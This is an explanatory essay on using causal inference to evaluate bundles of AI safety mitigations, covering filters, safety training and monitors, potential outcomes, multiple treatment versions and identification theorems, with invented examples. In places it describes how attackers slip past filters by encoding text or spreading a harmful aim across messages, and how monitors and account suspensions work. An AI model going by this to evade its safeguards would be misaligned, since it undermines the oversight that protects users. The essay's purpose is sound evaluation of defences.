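# Evaluating a bundle of AI safety mitigations by comparing it with none

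## What a bundled safety comparison is, and the causal terms it needs

A bundled safety comparison tests an AI system with several safety measures, or mitigations, switched on together against the same system with them switched off. Typical mitigations are filters on what users send, training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and monitors that check the system while it runs. Several mitigations that a developer introduces or tests as one intervention form a *bundle*, and each mitigation in it is a *component*. The result of the comparison is usually one number, such as the drop in the share of conversations that contain a harmful answer. The difference in average outcome between "bundle on" and "bundle off" is the *aggregate contrast*.

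Suppose the developer of a chatbot ships an input filter, a retrained model and a monitor in a single release. In the month before the release, 40 of every 10,000 conversations contained a harmful answer, and in the month after, 10 did (both figures are invented). The filter may have caused the whole drop, while the other two components did nothing. Perhaps the filter and the retrained model stop exactly the same requests, in which case the developer could drop either one and lose nothing. Or the release may have had no effect, and the rate fell because a few persistent attackers moved to a rival chatbot that month. A fall of 30 per 10,000 is consistent with all three explanations, and the developer needs to know which is true to decide what to keep.

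Real releases look much like this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes new training against attacks, changes to alignment work from the pre-training data onward, and wider monitoring, all introduced in one launch. It also claims improvements over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, describes a safety stack that is "more than the sum of its parts". This is a claim about how the components work together, and comparing the full stack with no mitigations cannot establish it.

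Developers still have a good reason to bundle safeguards, because any single one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual response, defence-in-depth, which puts several safeguards in sequence so that if one fails, another may still stop the harm.

### What the components do

An input filter checks a user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Each typically scores how harmful the text looks and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. Attackers disguise their text to get past the filters, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can decode common encodings such as Base64, which turns a sentence into an unreadable string of characters. It also recommends that filters consider the earlier conversation, because a user can spread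 a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages.

Safety training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they rate well. In adversarial training, the developer constructs attacks and trains the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers can keep finding new ones. Safety training is awkward to include in an on/off test because the developer has to run a different model to remove it, whereas a filter can be switched off in a running system.

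A monitor checks for signs of misuse or misbehaviour while people are using the system. It can analyze the conversation, the model's written reasoning, or its activations, which are the internal numbers from which the model computes its answer. OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6 Sol's activations, and when they suggest that a harmful answer is coming, its system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check determines whether to block it. Other monitors analyze many conversations together and can lead to action against an account. Because detection doesn't prevent harm by itself, a monitor's effect depends on how the developer has set up the system to respond.

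### Two outcomes for every conversation

Asking what the bundle caused means asking how the same conversations would have gone without it. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment. Here the unit is a conversation and the treatment is the bundle, so Y(1) is the outcome with the bundle on and Y(0) is the outcome with it off. Each outcome is 1 if the conversation produces a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. All the entries below are invented.

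| Conversation | Y(0), bundle off | Y(1), bundle on | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | Bundle actually on? | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curious user asks for something dangerous | 1 | 0 | −1 | No | 1 |
| 2. User pastes a known jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat refusals) | 1 | 0 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| 3. Skilled attacker tries a new jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Student asks for homework help | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

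Three of the four conversations would go wrong if the bundle were off for all of them, and one would if it were on for all of them. The *average effect* is therefore 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, which is also the average of the four individual effects. In a live product, each conversation happens only once, with or without the bundle, so we can observe only one of its two outcomes in the table. This is why Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, describe the potential-outcomes approach as treating causal inference as a missing-data problem.

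The last two columns show how an analyst who sees only what happened can misjudge the bundle's effect. Suppose the operator turned the bundle on only for accounts that already looked suspicious, which covered conversations 2 and 3. One of those two conversations produced a harmful answer, and so did one of the two without the bundle. The observed difference is therefore zero, even though harmful conversations would fall from three with the bundle off for everyone to one with it on for everyone. This is *confounding*, which occurs when the groups being compared already differed before treatment in ways that affect the outcome. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives the reverse case, also with made-up data. In a population of twenty, heart transplants have no average effect on deaths, yet 7 of the 13 people with a transplant die and only 3 of the 7 without one. This pattern would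 arise if sicker patients tended to get the hearts. The release in the opening example is also open to confounding, because whether a conversation got the bundle depended on the month, and other things that changed between months could also have affected the outcome.

*Randomisation* breaks the link because it assigns the bundle without regard to which accounts are suspicious. If we pick two of the four conversations at random to get the bundle, the six possible picks give differences of −1/2, 0, −1, 0, −1 and −1/2. Their average is −1/2, the true effect. Any one pick can still mislead badly, as when the difference is 0, but with many thousands of conversations the spread around the true value becomes small.

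Software testers can also give the same unit both treatments, which doctors mostly cannot do. Hernán and Robins discuss this as a crossover experiment. They say it shows an individual effect only if the first treatment leaves no trace and neither the effect nor the untreated outcome changes over time. These conditions are very strong for a person, but they nearly hold for a fixed prompt sent to two fresh copies of a system. The exception is the randomness in how models choose words, which turns each entry of the table into a probability. OpenAI does something similar when it compares whole models. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and compared the rate of disallowed content with the rate when GPT-5.5 wrote the final replies again. Because this design keeps the conversation fixed up to the last reply, it cannot capture a live user who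 might rephrase and try again after a refusal.

### The quantity to estimate

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an evaluation is supposed to estimate. Hernán and Robins say that defining an average effect requires an outcome, two actions to compare, and a population. The claim "Our safeguards cut harmful answers" doesn't specify any of these precisely enough. A more precise version might compare the share of conversations with at least one answer that breaks a written policy under the bundle as configured on a given date with the share under the same model with no filter or monitor. The population might be all conversations of adult users in one month. If the population were attacks by hired experts instead, the estimand would be different even if the software were the same.

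The statement should also give the scale, such as a ratio or a difference. Hernán and Robins compare a risk of 3 in a million with a risk of 1 in a million, which gives a ratio of 3 and a difference of 0.000002. A reader who sees only one of these gets a poor idea of the other. OpenAI gave both when it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

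### The assumption behind the notation

Writing Y(1) takes for granted that a conversation has a single outcome with the bundle on. The statistician Donald Rubin gave a name in 1980 to the assumption that licenses this, the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. It has two parts:

- **No interference between units.** One unit's outcome does not depend on which treatment another unit received.
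- **No multiple versions of treatment.** Everything under the label "treated" is the same treatment, at least as far as the outcome is concerned.

Chatbot safeguards can violate the no-interference assumption. OpenAI may restrict or suspend an account after its monitors flag a pattern of misuse. In a trial that randomises conversations, someone whose first conversation had the bundle on might lose their account and never start a second one with it off. The "off" group then contains fewer determined attackers than it otherwise would, so its rate of harm falls and the trial understates the bundle's effect. Randomising accounts instead of conversations solves that problem, but it doesn't help when attackers share working jailbreaks, because someone may develop an attack on an unprotected account that others later use on a protected one.

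The no-versions part is harder to satisfy. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery, where the same patient could have different outcomes if surgeons differ in skill. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k, where k is the surgeon in this example. The simpler notation Y(a) is safe only if Y(a, k) is the same for every k, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. Whether it holds depends on the outcome being measured. For example, a blocked user might see either a plain refusal or an offer to retry on a weaker model. This choice might have no effect on the number of harmful answers but a large effect on how many people leave without help.

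*Consistency* is a closely related assumption that connects potential outcomes with data. It holds that if a unit received treatment a, its observed outcome equals Y(a). Hernán and Robins show how this can fail with the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms by age 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "His outcome after gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has two values, and the observed outcome can't be equated with it until someone specifies how he gained the weight. The assumption makes sense again once the notation includes the version of treatment, k, so that the observed outcome equals Y(a, k) for the treatment and version the unit actually received.

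Randomisation does not remove the difficulty. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation, with identical populations and the same protocol. In one, high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. Both trials are sound, but they measure the effects of different versions of the operation.

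### How many things "safeguards on" can mean

A filter's threshold is the clearest case. Suppose the filter in the invented table stops conversation 2 only at a strict setting. At a laxer setting, Y(1) for that conversation becomes 1, two of the four conversations go wrong with the bundle on, and the average effect shrinks from −1/2 to −1/4. Both settings count as "on". A product that uses the strict setting for some users and the lax one for others has an effect between these two values, and VanderWeele and Hernan work out when data can identify such an average. OpenAI's thresholds for acting against accounts vary by product surface, and vetted security researchers and biologists get a more permissive configuration than everyone else.

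The order of the components can matter too, and a list of components doesn't show it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) describes a pipeline whose input layer cleans up stray characters and typing errors and rejects requests that look like attacks, with some rejected early. One of its detectors is a perplexity check, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Cleaning up the text before this check may remove the oddities it is meant to detect, while cleaning up afterwards may lead the check to reject a harmless user who types badly.

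The safeguards also vary by model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ, and it uses them on Sol and Terra but not on Luna, the smallest of the family. "The GPT-5.6 safeguards" therefore refers to different sets of components within a single launch. After a flag, the company may add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account, depending on the circumstances. To illustrate with invented numbers, three thresholds, two orders, three models and four responses would make 72 configurations that all count as "on".

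The "off" condition can also have different versions. When OpenAI runs its disallowed-content evaluations "without system-level safeguards", the model under test has still been through safety training. Comparing the full product with that baseline estimates what the system-level safeguards add to a safety-trained model, which may be very little if the training already handles most requests. The same safeguards could have a much larger effect on a model without safety training.

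No description of a treatment can include every detail, and it only needs those that could affect the outcome. Hernán and Robins observe that a study of running need not specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, since experts agree that direction makes no difference to health, though they concede that such agreement can turn out to be wrong. For a safeguard bundle, it presumably makes no difference which data centre hosts the filter. The threshold, the model and the response to a flag do matter, and if a published result omits them, readers can't tell what the treatment was.

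### Who makes these comparisons, and what they decide

Developers make most bundled safety comparisons, and they do so before a release. Many have now published frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks commonly require developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities before mitigation and analyze the remaining risk afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. An internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. That decision depends more on the level of harm with the bundle on than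 on how much the bundle reduces harm. With invented numbers, a bundle that cuts a rate of harm from 40% to 20% has a bigger effect than one that cuts it from 2% to 1%, but leaves a much more dangerous product.

Deciding whether to remove one component requires a different comparison, between the full bundle and the bundle without that component. Developers may want to remove a safeguard because safeguards have drawbacks. Filters use computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber safeguards create friction for harmless users. OpenAI removed a safeguard with GPT-5.6, for example. It had deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting to stop them from overwriting users' data, but it trained that caution into GPT-5.6 and dropped the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for avoiding overwrites was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's. That comparison combines the loss of the prompt with new training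 and a new model, so it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the old prompt would come much closer to isolating it.

When a developer reuses a bundle in another product, its effect may not carry over at all. OpenAI shipped updated models in ChatGPT with the same set of safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6, and built protections for its GPT-Live-1 voice models to be on par with its safety stack for text, with some additions for voice. These are reasonable engineering choices, but an effect measured on typed conversations with one model is specific to that model, those thresholds and those users. People who speak to a voice assistant may ask for different things and attack it in different ways. In the terms above, even a bundle with the same components is a new version applied to a new population.

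## Stating exactly what the comparison estimates

When "safeguards on" can mean dozens of configurations, an evaluator often can't test each one separately because nobody logged which configuration each conversation ran under. The overall comparison can also be more useful than separate results for each configuration. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a patient who can decide whether to have surgery but not who operates. This patient needs to know the average result across the surgeons who might do it. A company that buys a safety bundle and leaves the thresholds to the supplier is in the same position. VanderWeele and Hernan work out what such an average means and what data an evaluator needs to estimate it.

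### Regimes and policies

VanderWeele and Hernan use *regime* for one treatment a in one version k, such as the bundle with its input filter at the strict setting. Y(a, k) is the outcome under that regime. A *policy* specifies only the treatment and leaves the version to whatever rule assigns versions in practice, even if nobody knows the rule.

To define the effect of a policy, we need the version that each unit would get under each treatment. Call this K(a), in a slightly simplified form of their notation. With E for the average over the population, the overall effect is

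E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))].

The first term is the average outcome if every product had the bundle, each in the version it would have received. The second is the average outcome if no product had the bundle, each under the version of "no bundle" it would have had.

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 attacks against every product a company offers and records the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful result. The bundle comes in two versions. One has a strict filter and cuts the attack success rate by 40 percentage points, and the other has a lax filter and cuts it by 0. Half of the products would get each version, so the overall effect is ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20 points (all these numbers are invented). This is the correct effect of the policy, although no individual product gets a 20-point cut, and it depends on the mix of versions as well as on the software. If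 the company moved to 80% strict filters, the effect would rise to 32 points although neither version had changed. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a statement like "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions. A report of the 20-point effect should therefore also state the 50/50 mix.

A treatment like this, with one label and several versions that have different effects, is a *compound treatment*. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, interprets the ordinary estimate for such a treatment as the result of a hypothetical trial. In one arm, each unit gets a version drawn at random from those in use among similar treated units. In the other, the draw is from those in use among similar untreated units. When nobody knows what the versions are, it is hard to say precisely what the estimate means, nobody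 could run the trial, and nobody can properly judge whether the comparison is confounded. A developer with good configuration logs mostly avoids these problems, but readers of its published estimate avoid them only if it also publishes the mix of versions.

VanderWeele also gives a real example of a combined score that hides differences between its components. A study of 76,362 nurses scored each woman's social integration by adding up religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marital status. The best-connected quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than the least-connected quarter. When the researchers examined the four indicators separately, only attending religious services more than once a week showed evidence of an association, with a rate 18% lower. The other three showed almost no association. VanderWeele says confounding may explain some of this,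 but a "safeguards score" that adds up four mitigations could mislead in the same way.

### Three effects and the data they need

An effect is *identified* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, are enough to calculate it. VanderWeele and Hernan prove separate identification results for the effect of a regime, the effect on units that got the treatment, and the overall effect of a policy. The data they require differ, mainly in how they deal with two kinds of background variable:

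- **C** covers variables that affect the outcome by some route other than the treatment and its version. How hard a product's users try to misuse it is one.
- **W** covers variables that affect which treatment or version a unit gets, and affect the outcome only in that way. In the surgery example W is a patient's health plan, which may influence both whether the patient has surgery and who operates.

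**Theorem 1** is about regimes. It gives the average outcome if every unit had treatment a in version k:

E[Y(a, k)] = Σ E[Y | A = a, K = k, C = c] × P(C = c), summed over the values of c.

This quantity is the average outcome among units that had that version, calculated within each group defined by C and then averaged across groups, weighting each by its share of the whole population. Subtracting the same quantity for another regime gives the effect of the first regime compared with the second. The evaluator must know which version each unit got, but does not need data on W. Units with different treatments and versions must also be comparable within each group defined by C.

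**Theorem 2** gives the effect on the treated, which answers the question "What did the bundle do for the products that have it?"

E[Y | A = 1] − Σ E[Y | A = 0, C = c] × P(C = c | A = 1).

The first term is the average outcome among treated units. The second estimates what their average outcome would have been without treatment, using untreated units reweighted to match them on C. This requires neither W nor any record of versions, but it assumes that the control has only one version. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* describes liver transplantation as having many versions, because donated livers differ in quality, while going without a transplant has only one.

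**Theorem 3** gives the overall effect of the policy:

The comparison estimates Σ {E[Y | A = 1, C = c, W = w] − E[Y | A = 0, C = c, W = w]} × P(C = c, W = w), summed over c and w.

It needs no record of versions either, but the evaluator has to adjust for W as well as C, and every combination of C and W must contain both treated and untreated units. The reasoning is that, among products alike in C and W, those with the bundle are a fair sample of all of them, and the mix of versions they got is representative too. Their average outcome then estimates the average if all products of that kind had the bundle.

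| Estimand | Question it answers for a bundle | Version records needed? | Adjust for C? | Adjust for W? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a regime (Theorem 1) | What would the strict version do everywhere? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on the treated (Theorem 2) | What did the bundle do where it ran? | No, if "off" has one version | Yes | No |
| Overall effect of a policy (Theorem 3) | What would the bundle do everywhere under current habits? | No | Yes | Yes |

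### When riskier products get the stricter version

Adjusting for W matters even though W affects harm only through the treatment and its version. An extension of the invented example shows why. The company has 400 products and labels 200 of them high-risk. The label depends on the type of customer and, for now, is unrelated to how easy a product is to attack. Without the bundle, 60% of the 1,000 attacks succeed against each product. The strict version lowers this to 20%, and the lax version leaves it at 60%. Managers of high-risk products are more likely to adopt the bundle and, if they adopt it, more likely to choose the strict version.

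| Label | Products | With bundle | Strict version | Lax version | Attack success with bundle | Attack success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 30% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 200 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| All | 400 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 34% | 60% |

If all 400 products adopted the bundle and the managers kept their habits, three quarters of the high-risk products and one quarter of the ordinary ones would have the strict version. That is half of all products, so the overall effect is still a cut of 20 points. But comparing the products that have the bundle with those that don't gives 34% against 60%, a difference of 26 points. This overstates the effect because high-risk products are overrepresented in the bundle group and are more likely to have the strict version. Theorem 3 corrects this by comparing products within each label. The cut is 30 points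 for high-risk products and 10 points for ordinary ones, and since each label covers half the products, the average is 20.

Of the 200 products with the bundle, 65% have the strict version, so the bundle cut attack success on those 200 products by an average of 0.65 × 40 = 26 points. This is the effect on the treated, which is why Theorem 2 can ignore W. It should not be used as a forecast for the whole company.

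VanderWeele and Hernan's own example has the same structure. Two health plans each cover half the patients, and members of one plan are three times as likely to have surgery and more likely to get the weaker of two surgeons. The true overall effect of surgery on the chance of the outcome is 0.286. The estimate is 0.271 without adjustment for health plan and 0.286 with it. The error is small in this example, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will be small in other cases.

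In practice a high-risk label probably tracks risk, which makes it part of C. Suppose that without the bundle 70% of attacks succeed against high-risk products and 50% against ordinary ones, and that the two versions still cut attack success by 40 and 0 points. The analyst's simple comparison is then 40% against 54%, a cut of 14 points, although the true overall effect is still 20 points and the effect on the treated 26. The simple comparison can therefore make the same bundle at the same company look better or worse than it is, depending on why managers adopt it.

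Randomisation solves part of this problem. If a coin toss decides which products get the bundle, nothing can be a common cause of treatment and version, and the simple comparison recovers 20 points without adjustment. But managers still choose the version. The bundle group would have 100 high-risk products, 75 of them with strict filters, and 100 ordinary products, 25 of them with strict filters. With the unequal baselines of 70% and 50%, attack success would average 25% across products with strict filters and 55% across those with lax ones. This 30-point difference understates the true effect of strictness, which is 40 points, because managers put the strict filters mostly on products that are easier to attack. To estimate the effect of strictness, the company must either randomise the version too or adjust for C as Theorem 1 requires.

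The two labels also show how differences between versions can look like differences between products. Each version works equally well on high-risk and ordinary products. But because the bundle cuts attack success by 30 points on high-risk products and 10 on ordinary ones, a reader might conclude that ordinary products respond less to safeguards. Lundberg (2019) warns in *Versions of Treatment* that apparent variation in a treatment's effect may come from variation in the treatment itself. VanderWeele and Hernan similarly suggest that when black and white patients receive a treatment equally often but have different health outcomes, one possible explanation is that they receive versions of different quality.

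### What happens if the bundle reaches more products

A company with these results would probably ask what it would gain by extending the bundle to the 200 products without it. The answer depends on which version of the bundle those products would get, and VanderWeele and Hernan give methods for setting the version by an explicit rule. They take the idea from research on a hypothetical programme in which everyone exercises at least 30 minutes a day. Under a *threshold intervention*, people who already exercise that much keep their current routine, and everyone else does exactly 30 minutes. Under a *representative intervention*, everyone else gets a duration drawn at random from similar people who already exercise at least 30 minutes.

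For the invented company, the threshold intervention would put the lax filter on all 200 remaining products and would not reduce attack success. The representative intervention, if "similar" means having the same label, would give the strict filter to three quarters of the 40 high-risk products and one quarter of the 160 ordinary ones, cutting attack success across the 200 products by an average of 14 points. Requiring the strict filter everywhere would cut it by 40 points. A perfectly run randomised trial would have reported a 20-point cut, because it would have measured the average effect across all 400 products under existing habits. It would therefore be wrong to say that "extending the bundle would cut attack success by 20 points" under any of these three rollout plans.

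### The version on paper and the version that ran

So far every product has run the version its records show. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, uses an invented prenatal programme to show what happens otherwise. Newborn mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 in hospitals with the programme and 2.6 per 1,000 in hospitals without it. If some hospitals left parts of the programme out or did them at the wrong time, 2.3 is the rate under the programme as those hospitals delivered it. People who ask for the programme's effect usually imagine hospitals carrying it out exactly as designed. Similarly, if a filter lets requests through whenever it is overloaded, a test measures the effect of the filter with its outages. A customer may well want to know that effect, but it isn't the effect of the filter as designed.

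Wrongly recording which group a unit belongs to is a separate problem. In Labrecque's example, misclassifying 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group shrinks the observed difference from 0.3 to 0.18 per 1,000. An estimate would be diluted in the same way if the dashboard showed a bundle as "on" when a failed update had switched it off.

*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) points out that what an experimenter randomises may not be precisely the treatment, because other things can come along with it. For example, turning on a bundle might slow every reply by two seconds, and some attackers might lose patience and leave. If the evaluator defines the treatment as "the switch is on", the delay is part of the treatment and doesn't bias the estimate. But it does bias an estimate of how well the filters recognise attacks. The paper also distinguishes groups defined by assignment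 from groups defined by what they actually received. Only comparing groups defined by assignment keeps the full protection of randomisation, so an evaluator who drops products where the bundle failed to start is making an observational comparison.

It is harder to say which version of a treatment an estimate applies to when studies are combined. *Are arms-based methods required to test the stable unit treatment value assumption* examines reviews of trials of a multi-component treatment against infections in intensive care. The trials used different versions of the treatment and found a range of effects, which raises the question of which version the pooled result applies to. The paper argues that this question goes beyond measuring how much the results vary or choosing a statistical model that allows for variation. Averaging published results for "layered safeguards" across several AI companies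 would raise the same question.

### Averages over versions and joint effects

"No single mitigation produces this effect" can mean two things. In the mixture example, it means that 20 points is an average over alternatives, because each product has either the strict or the lax filter.

Now take a bundle with two components: a monitor that flags suspicious accounts and a rule that suspends flagged accounts. Neither prevents attacks alone, because the monitor's flags have no effect unless someone acts on them, and the rule needs flags to act on. Together they cut attack success by 20 points on every product (this number is also invented), because suspensions interrupt attackers partway through their attempts. Again, no single mitigation has an effect of 20 points, but here every product gets the full reduction because it has both components.

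The bundle cuts attack success by 20 points in both cases, but the right decision differs. With the filters, the company should replace the lax version with the strict one, which would double the cut to 40 points. With the monitor and the suspension rule, there is no better version to switch to, and removing either component would eliminate the whole effect. A reader who knows only the 20-point figure can't tell which case applies.

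The theory of versions can represent the joint effect by treating the whole combination as one version. The label k then stands for a list, such as "monitor on, suspension on", and Y(1, k) is the outcome when everything on the list is running. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) likewise describes each version of a treatment as a list of sub-treatments. It assumes that the sub-treatments have no hidden versions, and shows that if this assumption holds for one description, it also holds for any more detailed one. But the assumption can hold for a detailed description and fail for a less detailed one. For example, "filter on" could cover two thresholds that "filter on at the strict threshold" would separate, so when in doubt an evaluator should record more detail.

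Treating the combination as one version gives only the effect of the combination. Finding out whether the monitor contributes anything without the suspension rule requires estimating the outcome with the monitor alone, which is another version and needs its own data. The size of the interaction between components also depends on the outcomes under such partial configurations. In practice, a bundle's effect can be both an average across versions and a joint effect of its components, for example when a monitor and suspension rule work only together and half the products run them with a faster response than the rest.

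*Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (2017) uses "version" only for unintended variation within what researchers regard as one treatment, which it separates from the deliberate study of competing treatments. Strict and lax filters are therefore separate treatments if an evaluator sets out to compare them. If the variation is only a nuisance, the paper offers a way to check whether versions with different effects exist without changing the usual confidence interval for the main comparison.

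### The versions of "off"

Theorem 2 depends on the control having a single version, but "no mitigations" can mean either a model that has never had safety training or one that has had it but runs without system-level safeguards, as in OpenAI's tests. Labrecque raises the same issue for the hospitals without the prenatal programme, which might follow one specific alternative, use no part of the programme, or continue their normal care. Normal care may also differ between hospitals.

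The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose 90% of attacks succeed against an untrained model, 20% against the same model after safety training, and 10% against the trained model with filters. The full bundle, training included, cuts attack success by 80 points, while the filters cut it by 10 points when added to the trained model. A company could truthfully publish either number under the heading "safeguards on versus off". (These figures are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.)

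A bundle can also be better than "off" on average and still do worse than one version of "off". Suppose that nine in ten unprotected models on a hosting service have had no safety training and one in ten has. If attacks succeed 90% of the time against the first kind and 20% against the second, the average without the bundle is 83%. Adding a filter bundle to a model without safety training lowers its rate to 40%. Using that combination everywhere would therefore reduce attack success by 43 points from the current unprotected average, but safety training with no filter would do better, at 20%. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that this can happen when the most effective version of the control is rarely used. The average comparison doesn't reveal this, so a company deciding what to deploy should compare the specific regimes.

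If the versions of "off" differ in effect, the evaluator can restrict the comparison to one version and report which one. The evaluator can also keep the mix and estimate the overall effect with Theorem 3, which allows several versions on both sides of the comparison but requires adjusting for whatever influences both adoption and version.

### How precisely must the intervention be defined?

Epidemiologists disagree about how much of this detail a causal claim requires. In his 2016 article *Does water kill?*, Miguel Hernán recommends specifying the versions of a treatment "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Lundberg's slides use Hernán's example, the London cholera epidemic of 1854, to show a question becoming more precise. The question starts as "Does drinking water kill?", then narrows to fresh water, then to a swig of it, then to a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August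 and 10 September. The final version also names the comparison, drinking only from other pumps, and specifies that people who fall ill don't start rehydration treatment.

A question about a bundle can be made specific in the same way. "Do the safeguards reduce harm?" might become "When the input filter runs at its strict threshold and accounts flagged by the monitor are suspended within an hour, does a smaller share of a fixed set of 1,000 attacks succeed than with the same trained model and both the filter and account monitor off?" Each added detail rules out some configurations that could have given a different answer.

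One objection is that the process has no natural end. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* quotes Hernán himself as saying: "The process of precisely specifying (versions of treatment) never ends." *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects more strongly. It argues that if a causal claim needs a specific intervention, states such as obesity or high blood pressure can no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists, who have long studied causes of disease as well as interventions, would study only interventions. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, add that the approach never makes clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

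VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, proposes that a hypothetical intervention is well defined for a given outcome and population if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, under it. The second option suits language models because a fixed configuration facing a fixed attack has a definite probability of failing, even though one run is not enough to determine it. An intervention described only as "safeguards on", with the threshold unspecified, generally has no such probability.

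Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, not an assumption. He says it holds even if different versions have side effects, which researchers should represent in their causal model. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that different ways of changing weight may affect survival differently without making the effect of obesity undefined. His do-operator, written do(X = x), stands for a minimal, idealised change that sets X to x and affects other things only through X. He compares obesity with tyre pressure, which a driver can change only by changing something else, such as the amount of air or its temperature, but which still affects how bumpy the ride is.

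Some quantities in AI safety, such as a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests, resemble obesity in this respect. A developer can raise the refusal rate by retraining the model or by rewriting its instructions. On Hernán's view, the developer should ask what effect the retraining or the new instructions have. Pearl's view also allows the developer to ask what effect refusals have, however they come about, and the answer could be useful. Pearl's example is that if smoking had no effect on cancer, higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer. Similarly, if refusing some category of request does not reduce harm, perhaps because the information is easy to find online, then no component that works only by producing more refusals of that kind will reduce harm.

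But a vaguely defined bundle still doesn't have a single effect under Pearl's approach. He says that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range of values, and that additional assumptions are needed to get a single one. "Turn on the strict or the lax filter" is the same kind of instruction. In the mixture example, its effect is anywhere from 0 to 40 points until someone specifies how often each filter applies. Pearl also accepts compound interventions, provided they are described in the model. The two camps therefore ask much the same of anyone writing up a bundle test, which is to state what the components were and how the versions were distributed.

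Their dispute is hardest to settle for things like obesity, which nobody can set directly. A developer can read a filter's threshold from a configuration file, so it has little excuse for not reporting it. How much more it should specify depends on the decision the comparison will inform. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) takes a sensible middle position, that multiple versions of a treatment shouldn't deter researchers from using the most relevant definition, but should lead them to state their question more precisely. Its example is "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner. The policy effect is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know what happens when companies adopt a bundle and run it as they see fit, even though they will run it differently, but it is nearly useless to an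 engineer choosing a threshold.

More recently, Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) evaluated the well-defined intervention assumption in applied epidemiological research. Their title, *Inconsistent consistency*, suggests they think it is used unevenly. Safety reports could be checked in a similar way. A developer that blames a bad result on "an outdated filter configuration" has accepted that the configuration is part of the treatment, so it needs to specify the configuration when it reports good results too.

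## Sorting the components by what they change

An evaluator who has written down the configuration knows which components ran, but not yet what each one can affect. An aggregate contrast compares one outcome in two arms, and the bundle can change what that outcome means, so the reported number can rise while harm falls. For example, a monitor may record incidents in the "on" arm that nobody would have noticed in the "off" arm, and the attacks that get past a filter to the model may be harder ones.

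### Four questions about each component

For each component, ask whether it changes:

1. which inputs reach the model;
2. what the model does with the inputs it gets;
3. whether anyone notices and records a harm;
4. what happens after the model has written an answer or chosen an action.

An input filter changes which inputs reach the model, and safety training changes what the model does with them. A monitor that only writes to a log changes what gets recorded. Output filters and account suspensions change what happens after the model produces an output. It helps to check each component for all four effects, because many have more than one. GPT-5.6 Sol's activation monitor, for example, both detects likely harmful answers and holds them back. An evaluator who files it under "monitoring" and measures only how often it flags will miss the answers it stopped.

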